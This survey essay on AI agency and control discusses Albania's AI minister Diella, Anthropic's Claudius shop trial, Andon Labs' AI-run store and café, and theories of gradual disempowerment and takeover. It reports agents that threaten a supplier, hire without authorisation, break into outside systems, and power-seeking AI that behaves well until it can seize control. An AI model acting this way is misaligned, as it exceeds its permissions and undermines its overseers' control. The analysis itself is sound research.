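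Luo and colleagues' cooling controller is at level 2 if its daily retraining counts as part of the running system. Between retraining rounds, it is at level 1. The plant goes back to its old rules when the AI breaks a limit, but this doesn't put the controller at level 3, because the AI doesn't choose to switch.

A higher level doesn't always mean a more capable system. The self-checking thermostat, which tests its heater every Monday and picks one of two rules, arguably reaches level 3, above a cooling controller that saves far more energy. And a general agent of the kind described in Richens and colleagues' theorem could be at level 1, since it can respond to any goal it is given by a fixed rule.

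Level 5 is the hardest to interpret. Eslami and Yu say the objective can include targets that a system generates while it runs. The cooling AI gives every chiller a new target temperature, so an engineer who treats the AI and the chillers as one controller could put it at level 5, even though it can't replace its goal of saving energy. Miehling and colleagues' distinction between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends helps clarify this. A language-model agent told to organise a conference may drop its plan for a hotel and look for a university hall. It has changed a sub-goal, but somebody else chose the goal of organising a conference. The agent would have autonomy in ends only if it could drop that goal too.

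Eslami and Yu developed the scale to study stability. Engineers have long known how to keep a controller stable if it adapts slowly or switches strategies only occasionally. A system that does both at once can become unstable even if either would have been safe alone, and reasoning or waiting for a tool adds delays. More agency can therefore make it harder for a system to keep what it controls steady.

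### Control over one's own actions

Even a level 5 system might only be doing what its program dictates. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) proposes a way to tell when a system controls what it does. On his account, free will has three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action. And its beliefs, desires or intentions must be what makes the difference to its actions. He calls this third condition *causal control*.

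List explains causal control with a committee member who raises an arm to vote "yes". The intention to vote "yes" controls the movement if the arm would have stayed down without it, and if the same intention would also have raised the arm in similar circumstances. The exact state of the person's neurons explains the movement less well, because a slightly different pattern of firing would have raised the arm too. For an AI system, the equivalent question is whether its actions vary with its goals and representations of the world, or whether only the details of its algorithm explain them.

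On this view, a computer can have choices even if it follows deterministic rules. A full description of its circuits may leave only one possible next step, while a description in terms of goals and beliefs leaves several options open. List thinks the second description is the one that matters for choice, for computers as much as for people. The system also doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible, and it can lie dormant between instructions, as a hibernating animal does.

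A thermostat seems to have causal control, since it would have left the heater off if its target had been lower. List still excludes it because a mechanical description explains it just as well and is arguably simpler, so there is no good reason to credit it with beliefs or choices. He treats a chess computer the same way, as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule.

The case for excluding the chess computer is less convincing. Nobody could write out the computer's rule position by position. In practice the rule is "make the move that scores best", which brings the computer's goal back into the description, as List concedes in a footnote. Orseau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a Go program. If explanatory value is the test, some narrow programs may control their own actions too, and they again differ from a general agent in breadth.

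Controlling one's own actions is also much less than controlling what happens, since the committee member controls their own arm but may still lose the vote. List doesn't require a person to have chosen their own character and desires, so an AI system could meet his conditions while pursuing only a goal that a user typed in.

### When people act on the answers

All these ways of grading are based on a system's internal properties, but a program that only answers questions can become part of an agent when somebody acts on its answers. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for their own proposal, the *Scientist AI*. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its designers would deliberately give it no goals.

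Suppose a concert promoter has a program that predicts outcomes. She lists 20 things she could do this week and asks how likely the hall is to sell out after each. She does the one with the highest probability, reports the new ticket sales and asks again. The program has no preference for a full hall, but the promoter and the program together pursue one, and they try something else when an advert stops working. Then she writes a short script that asks the questions, buys the adverts and enters the sales figures. The script and the program now form an agent that runs without her, although nobody has changed the program.

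Of the pillars, the program supplies the intelligence, and the script supplies the goal and the affordances. Two earlier cases followed the same pattern. Google's cooling system first advised operators and later acted on its own predictions, and a SCHUFA score came to count as a decision because of how banks used it.

This is a good objection to calling a system safe after inspecting only its design, but design still matters. If the promoter put a credit-scoring formula in the same loop, she would get endless credit scores. The loop can pursue only goals that the program's knowledge covers, and Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a loop competent at many long tasks must contain a broad and fairly accurate world model. A program's design therefore limits what kind of agent people can make from it, but whether they make one depends on how they use it.

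Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the Scientist AI estimate the risk of each answer and withhold any that is too likely to cause harm. The checker would need to be at least as capable as the system it checks. They don't expect technical measures to be enough, because someone who wants an agent can deliberately build the loop, so they also call for laws and international treaties.

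## An AI minister and an AI shopkeeper

In 2025 the Albanian government made a language model its minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state, and the AI company Anthropic had one run a small shop. There is much better evidence that the shopkeeper made decisions than that the minister did.

### How Diella got its title

Albania's system is called Diella, which means "sun". It first appeared in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025). It helped people find their way around the site and obtain official documents. The state's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

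On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and help make public tenders, in which companies bid for contracts, "100% free of corruption". Explaining his reasons later to the New York Times, he said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" (quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026).

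Accounts of Diella's job differ. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it would assess each bid independently and objectively. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, it would manage all public tenders and award the contracts. If Diella only assessed bids, an official would still choose the winner, at least on paper. But if officials always chose the company it ranked highest, the difference between assessing and deciding would mostly disappear, as it did when banks followed SCHUFA's credit scores.

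Reporter.gr adds that the government had not explained how people would supervise Diella or what would stop someone from manipulating it. Rama's claims about what Diella would do in tenders are well documented, but there is little public evidence of what it has done. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital "children", AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. The announcement shows how he presents the system, but it gives no information about who wins contracts.

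### What the decree says

The legal basis for Diella's role is Article 2 of a presidential decree. In AI World's translation, it states that the prime minister exercises "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Reports give different dates for the decree, from 12 to 19 September 2025, perhaps because President Bajram Begaj signed several decrees while Rama was forming his government. The German broadcaster DW points out that Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members Begaj approved.

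The decree gives Rama the responsibility that goes with authority, and it is doubtful whether Diella has even the recognised right to decide. CP24 (2025) reports that when journalists asked Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril likewise wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was not really part of the government.

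The constitutional objections start from the same gap. AI World notes that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers do not provide for an AI. DW cites Article 100, which applies to members of the Council of Ministers, and writes that the decree gave Rama control over something with no legal existence. The opposition also objected to Rama's direct responsibility for Diella, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*.

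Leaving Diella off the list avoids the question of whether software can be a minister. But if Diella isn't a minister, it doesn't have a minister's powers. A company that lost a tender could then argue that nobody with the legal power to award the contract had done so, unless an official had also approved the award.

Some observers in the region worry that governments will use political avatars as scapegoats. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes one who joked, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Article 2 makes this harder legally because it names the person responsible. But if Diella did decide every tender in the country, Rama could check only a few of the decisions, so the software would have operational control even though he held the authority. Diella's present role is too unclear to tell whether he has given up any operational control.

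### What an incorruptible assessor would miss

A program that takes no bribes can still help a corrupt official. Suppose a ministry wants 200 laptops. Several companies offer suitable ones for €900 each, but an official requires a screen size that only one supplier sells, at €1,400 per laptop. An AI that applies the requirements strictly will reject all the cheaper bids, and the state will pay €100,000 too much. The AI will have assessed each bid correctly, but the official had rigged the requirements before any bids came in.

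The people who maintain the software are another weak point. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An open investigation doesn't prove that, and the allegation concerns the agency's own dealings rather than anything Diella produced. But it does weaken Rama's argument that Diella has no cousins to favour, because the people who run it may have some. In Zhengzhou, too, officials could control the health code app by having its data changed.

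Diella also faces a lawsuit over its appearance, including a request to suspend it that could not be made against a human minister. The actress Anila Bisha had agreed to let the state use her face and voice for the assistant on e-Albania, but not, she says, for a minister. She is demanding €1 million. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead, Ta Nea reports.

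Despite this, Rama has kept the project. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he defended it before the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, saying his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The first instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial.

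The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was given a starting balance and told to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic's employees. It also kept notes, because the model could take in only part of the shop's history at a time.

People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and charged Claudius by the hour. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.

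Within these limits, Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted one too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items". After another employee suggested taking advance orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It refused requests for dangerous goods.

Claudius also lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid.

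Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discounts. When one customer questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. By Chin and colleagues' definition, nobody was in control of the goal of making a profit, because the system Anthropic had chosen did not reliably achieve it.

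On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused this behaviour or how Claudius recovered. Claudius couldn't have carried out its threat because it had no way of reaching another supplier, but an agent with a working email account and a bank card might have.

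### Better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic continued the trial with newer versions of Claude and added machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. According to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, weeks in which the business lost money became rare.

Claudius could now see what each item had cost. It could also compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was a simple requirement to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and deliveries took longer, but the quotes became realistic. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

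Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000, giving $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business may have improved in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

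The two agents also tried to do things they had no right to do. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it was not authorised to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote on what to call the manager, Claudius accepted one man's unsupported claims about how his colleagues had voted and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to give the position back to Cash.

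Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test a machine, and they persuaded it to give away its snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

### A store and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on from vending machines and opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an AI agent. Luna, the store's agent, runs on Claude. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a corporate credit card and premises on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs told it to open a store and make a profit. The trade site blooloop reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna also interviewed about 20 job applicants by video call with its camera off.

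After five months, the $100,000 had shrunk to just over $60,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The store had taken in about $20,000 and spent about the same on Claude. Revenue was roughly $130 a day, while rent alone costs about $250. Luna had estimated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, which is one likely reason for the poor sales.

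The true loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. If the revenue went into the budget, the store spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent and AI costs would account for $57,500 of that, leaving about $2,500 for stock, furnishings and two full-time employees' wages. Andon Labs must have paid for some of these separately.

In August, headlines said that Luna had dismissed a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to look for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

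The newsletter LobsterBlog, citing TIME magazine, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and suggested dismissal only after a manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. That account is second-hand, but in both versions the lab raised the subject. If so, the roles of the credit score and the loan officer were partly reversed, since the program recommended what people already wanted.

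The café's agent, Mona, had a budget of $21,000 and first ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity, internet access, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating. But within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken in only $5,700. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

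The results had not improved by November 2026, although Mona was by then using a newer model from OpenAI. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026) explains part of the problem. In the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste fell, but families and office workers who came in for lunch walked out again.

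### Which goals were their own?

The next table compares Diella with the two agents whose work is best documented.

| | Diella | Claudius | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal it was given | tenders free of corruption | a profit, without going bankrupt | open a store and make a profit |
| What it chose | unclear | stock, prices, discounts | stock, prices, opening hours, decor, which applicants to hire |
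| What people did | unclear | physical work; later also approved purchases | served customers, employed the staff, carried out the dismissal |
| Who can end its role | the government | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

People gave all three systems their main goals. The shopkeepers then set sub-goals, such as selling metal cubes or offering advance orders. Mona's decision to eliminate waste is the clearest example of an agent setting its own goal, and it harmed the goal it was meant to serve. Like the booksellers' programs that priced a book at $23 million, Mona achieved a smaller goal at the expense of sales. None of the agents is known to have given up the goal of making a profit, so they reach the top of Eslami and Yu's five levels of agency only if changing a sub-goal counts.

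Some of their behaviour came neither from their instructions nor from a goal they had set. Nobody told Claudius to please its customers at the company's expense. Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful made it act more like a friend than a trader. Luna was similarly lenient with its staff. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. When an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the store 91 minutes late, it recorded "no issue". Knowing what an agent will aim at therefore requires looking at its training and past behaviour as well as its instructions.

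Luna also has less power over its staff than the word "manager" suggests. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote, according to Fortune (2026), though it added, "For now." According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

Still, the shopkeepers have a kind of operational control. People stock the shelves that Luna tells them to stock and work the shifts it gives them, though any authority Luna has over them depends on Andon Labs' permission. Diella has a minister's title, but there is no clear evidence that it runs anything.

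### Acting without permission

Agents can also gain operational control that nobody has agreed to. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, after finding that they were probably its own. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April.

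These agents had no title and no permission from the owners of the systems they acted on. They could still act on those systems for a time, because operational control depends on what an AI system can do, not on what anyone has allowed. The companies that ran the agents could stop them, but only after noticing, which took OpenAI about a week and Anthropic, for its earliest case, probably months. Claudius, by contrast, announced the wrong chief executive in front of the people running the trial.

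### How much can a small trial show?

Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that Andon Market has no clear purpose "beyond as a marketing tool for the startup behind it". Even if the founders sincerely want to test AI managers, the conditions make it hard to draw conclusions about larger businesses. Andon Labs covers the store's losses. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, admits that some customers come because an AI runs the store. The staff also know they are part of an experiment, so they may be unusually patient with the AI's mistakes, such as ordering eggs they can't cook.

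Such people make the agents look more capable than they are. If Anthropic's employees hadn't intervened, Claudius might have signed an illegal contract and hired a guard for less than the minimum wage. But other conditions of the trials made the agents look worse. Few shops have customers who spend months trying to trick the shopkeeper, as Anthropic's employees did, and a human shopkeeper would probably also have lost money running a fridge next to free drinks. The trials show fairly well what kinds of mistake these agents make, but not how often they would make them in an ordinary business.

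They are weaker evidence on whether an owner can keep control of a larger business. Andon Labs' founders say they monitor every interaction. A program continually compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff if Luna breaks a rule, and a member of the lab's staff is its main human contact. That is a lot of supervision for a store with two employees. If every store in a chain of 500 needed as much, using AI agents would save few managers, so the owner would have good reason to supervise each agent much less closely.

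Stopping the agents also costs Andon Labs very little, because neither business makes money. The owner of a profitable chain would lose income each day its agents were off, and might no longer employ anyone who could do their work. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, says that more ruthless models made more money in the lab's tests. If the same were true in real shops, owners could lose the most income by stopping the agents that most needed it.

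## Can a society lose control without any AI gaining it?

Andon Labs can switch off its AI shopkeeper. But if most shops, banks and ministries ran on such systems, and anyone who switched theirs off lost out to rivals who hadn't, people might be unable to change their society's direction even though no machine was in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence in roughly this way. They contrast this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and suddenly seize power.

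### An argument in five premises

Slightly condensed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, partly because they need people as workers, customers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI replaces this need piece by piece, because each company or government gains an advantage by using it.
3. Institutions that need people less also respond to them less. Votes, strikes and boycotts lose force, and so does the unspoken pressure to keep a workforce healthy and educated.
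4. The economy, culture and the state pull one another along, since whoever gains power in one can use it in the others.
5. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, although nobody planned it and no AI took over.

Premise 1 can be true even if today's institutions are unjust. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states and markets have done appalling things, but point out that even the worst of them have depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

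For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So people mostly make things for other people and buy things with their wages. The invented figures below show what could happen if AI did more of the work.

| | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | 60% | $60 |
| Later | $400 | 20% | $80 |
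| Later still | $1,000 | 5% | $50 |

In the second row, workers are a third richer than before, but their wages pay for only a fifth of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the third row, workers are also poorer than at the start, even though the economy is ten times as large. If companies running AI then outbid them for land and energy, they may struggle to meet basic needs, which is *absolute disempowerment*.

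Workers could make up the difference by owning shares in the AI companies. But Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's warning that ownership may not preserve power when an economy grows very fast. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Wages might not give much warning either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages therefore don't count against the argument, though we would also see them if it were wrong.

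The best evidence for premise 3 comes from *rentier states*, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. This shows the proposed mechanism at work without any AI. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive the loss of some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

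An AI-run state might be harder to hold to account than an oil state. An oil state still needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did their work, the government would no longer have to worry about them refusing.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually die out. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an example in which the harm was small. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get even another company's model to adopt the same character, although nobody had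 decided to preserve it.

An obvious remedy, covered in Premise 4, is to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem. Citizens would depend on the government's goodwill for their income, and they would lose their economic leverage over it because it would no longer rely on their taxes.

They also use the tobacco industry to show that the links between institutions don't inherently favour people. For decades, the industry spent money to influence laws and public opinion. But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the links can work in people's favour too. Whether the same could happen with AI depends on why governments acted. If they acted because voters demanded it, it could happen again as long as votes count. If they acted mainly because sick workers are expensive, the correction depended on a need for people that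 AI would remove.

### Which premises need general agents?

Kulveit and colleagues write that no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs" is necessary for a society to lose control. They also assume that AI will compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which no single narrow optimiser could do. The two claims are compatible because a system can have general abilities without pursuing goals of its own. The next table goes through the argument with this distinction in mind.

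| Step | Would narrow systems be enough? |
|---|---|
| Replacing people in particular tasks | Yes: credit scoring and cooling control are examples |
| Leaving displaced workers with no other job to move to | Probably not, unless someone can build new systems as fast as people learn new jobs |
| Choosing which ideas spread | Yes: ranking programs already do this |
| Producing most of the ideas | No, this takes broad language abilities, though not agency |
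| Using economic power to influence laws | Yes, if people do the lobbying; AI would need to be a general agent to do it by itself |
| Defeating determined attempts to reverse the process | Perhaps for a while, through people's own incentives; in the long run this seems to need general agents |

The argument depends mostly on the step about displaced workers. Earlier automation tended to move people into other work because it left some tasks to them. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Suppose a program replaces bookkeepers, and a bookkeeper retrains as a tax adviser in two years. If engineers need five years to build a tax-advice program, she has three years in her new job before the program threatens it, and she can use that time to start training for another. But if a general system can learn tax advice in a week, it will be able to do her new job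 long before she has finished retraining.

Many narrow systems could therefore weaken people's position in one occupation after another. To remove the need for people altogether, they would also have to cover new occupations, which takes either general AI or a very fast way of producing narrow AI.

### Control lost in a flood

Chin and colleagues describe a simpler way to lose control that requires no general AI. AI can produce more kinds of disturbance than an institution has the range of responses, or "requisite variety", to counter.

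The courts are one example. AI has made fake evidence cheap to produce, but checking whether a recording is real is still expensive. A court can therefore follow all its procedures and still become worse at reaching the right verdict.

Another example is scientific publishing, where AI lets people write poor papers in large numbers. Suppose a journal normally receives 250 papers a month and its reviewers can read 300. If another 650 arrive, nearly all of them worthless, the reviewers can read only a third of the 900. If the editor picks those at random, they will include about 83 of the original 250. The journal has lost control of its goal, which was to publish the best work it receives. The people behind the worthless papers haven't gained control of the journal, because they can't reliably get any particular paper in, and no AI has gained control either.

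These examples show that control can disappear without passing to anyone, as it did in the flash crash. But each concerns a single institution, which can respond. One open-access archive now accepts survey articles and position papers in computer science only if they have already passed peer review elsewhere. This rule probably keeps out some honest work too, but the archive can handle its submissions again.

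For a whole society to lose control in this way, many institutions would have to fail together, or faster than they could change their rules. Chin and colleagues see a risk of this in how few companies supply language models. By late 2025, three suppliers accounted for an estimated 88% of companies' use of language models in their own software. One faulty model could mislead thousands of offices on the same day, whereas human clerks make different mistakes at different times.

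Some critics say that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. Chin and colleagues would answer that whether humanity has control depends on the goal. In their example, people discovered that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. Humanity had a working control loop for protecting the ozone layer, even if it has none for, say, preventing war.

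### Christiano, Ngo and the easily measured goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an earlier version of the slow catastrophe in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He attributes it to machine learning being better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones make Bob vote for Alice. It can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result.

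A police force can measure complaints more easily than crime. A program that reduces complaints might begin by sending patrols to the right streets and later achieve more by discouraging people from complaining. At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As society becomes harder to understand, they need AI to find the failures too, and they also judge that AI by measurable results. Eventually, people's own reasoning about the future they want has little effect on what happens.

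AI does gain control in the second part of Christiano's post, where training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because that gets them more influence, and stop when people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Military leaders might then find that their orders have no effect.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later questioned the first part. He took it to be about narrow, non-agentic systems that companies felt compelled to use, and doubted that such systems could do so much damage. A police program that kept complaints down despite journalists, surveys and angry citizens would have to predict their actions months ahead. That takes broad reasoning and planning, so the program would be a misaligned general agent, a danger researchers had already described. Ngo added that an AI with such broad understanding should be easier to train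 on vague goals like "prevent crime". He expected people to restrict technologies that were doing obvious harm, and large companies to have enough money to survive without the worst of them.

Christiano replied that his argument was about systems that understand the world well, and had never depended on their being narrow or lacking agency. People would still *choose* those systems by trial and error, keeping the ones that measured well, because they wouldn't understand how the systems worked. A system that learned to raise a measured score over 100 days might go on to pursue something similar over 10,000 days. Both seemed to agree that whether it would instead learn what people really wanted was an open question about how training generalises.

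Ngo considered Facebook's feed a weak, non-agentic influence on the future. Christiano thought it doesn't aim to polarise people any more than a toaster aims to fill the world with toast. If it does polarise them, that is a side effect, and a better feed wouldn't necessarily polarise them more.

So Christiano's post doesn't support the claim that narrow optimisers alone could bring about a slow catastrophe, although readers sometimes cite it for that. Ngo's objection also remains strong. A narrow program can keep damaging something that nobody defends, but it can't easily defeat people who notice the damage and change their tactics.

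The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments under the post, that the halfway state was unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like manipulative feeds, while people who had lost the power to undo them would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the period he had described could be brief and that AI systems might take over by force perhaps a year or so later. On this view, a society could lose control without any AI gaining it, but only for a short time.

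In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people who delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees" might be unable to reverse the change. By then, nearly everyone who does anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose a reversal and be strong enough to prevent it. The argument assumes systems that care about the outcome, so it also depends on general agents.

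### Would people still be giving the orders?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler offered a more hopeful picture of very capable AI. He argued that AI could become able to do almost any task without becoming a single agent that pursues its own goals. Companies would offer many *services*, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing an engine part or checking the design. Some services would help develop new ones. People would decide what to ask for and choose among the results.

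If Drexler is right, the danger of a single AI system rebelling is much smaller, but premise 2 of Kulveit and colleagues' argument becomes easier to satisfy. A thousand services that follow orders can replace a company's staff as completely as one general agent can, and the dismissed workers lose the same wages. The manager still gives the orders, but the staff can no longer withhold their work. Drexler's model therefore mostly answers fears of a takeover. People could also still connect the services into an agent, just as the concert promoter's script made an agent out of a program that only made predictions.

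The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about the pace of change and what institutions can do. They distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products, and both from the much slower reorganisation of work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, with many people moving into jobs supervising it. Companies and regulators can use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

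The slow spread of AI control among data-centre operators fits this view. Slow change gives people time to adapt, but a gradual loss of control can still become complete. The main disagreement is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business.

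Each side is probably right about different industries. A data centre that overheats loses money and customers, so its owner has good reason to pay for oversight. A bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower hardly notices, and shops profit when their pricing programs drift towards higher prices together. We should therefore expect oversight to survive best where mistakes hurt the company that makes them, and to need laws where they hurt someone else.

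Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that laws also have a limit. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it, and a country that gives up AI profits on its own may fall behind countries that don't. They therefore regard such rules mainly as stopgaps. Narayanan and Kapoor are less pessimistic about institutions, but they don't dismiss the problem. They consider inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding more important than the catastrophes people usually associate with AI.

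*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But gradual change gives people many chances to interrupt it. A large accident or mass unemployment, for example, might bring to power a government that halts the process halfway. Kasirzadeh's account does include a shock, but it makes things worse, because small harms have already weakened society and the shock causes it to collapse.

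### Aguirre's five properties

Aguirre, who had earlier distinguished autonomy, generality and intelligence, thinks the decisive threat comes instead from superintelligent agents. *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that they would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. Such an agent would have a reason to resist control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. It would also work much faster than its supervisors and do things too complicated for them to follow.

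He lists five properties of meaningful human control. People must be able to understand what a system is doing (*comprehensibility*), change its goals (*goal modification*), set limits it will not cross (*behavioural boundaries*), overrule particular decisions (*decision override*) and turn it off (*emergency shutdown*).

SCHUFA's credit score is a good test, because its program doesn't resist anything. The answer depends on whose control we examine.

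| Property | SCHUFA | A bank that follows the score | An applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Yes | Largely not: it doesn't know the calculation | In part, through a right to an explanation |
| Goal modification | Yes, it can change what the score predicts | No, though it can change its minimum score | No |
| Behavioural boundaries | Yes, the program only produces a number | Yes, it decides what the number can trigger | Only those that the law sets |
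| Decision override | It can correct wrong data | Yes, but it almost never lends when the score is too low | Can contest some decisions |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes | It can stop using scores if its staff can still assess people | No |

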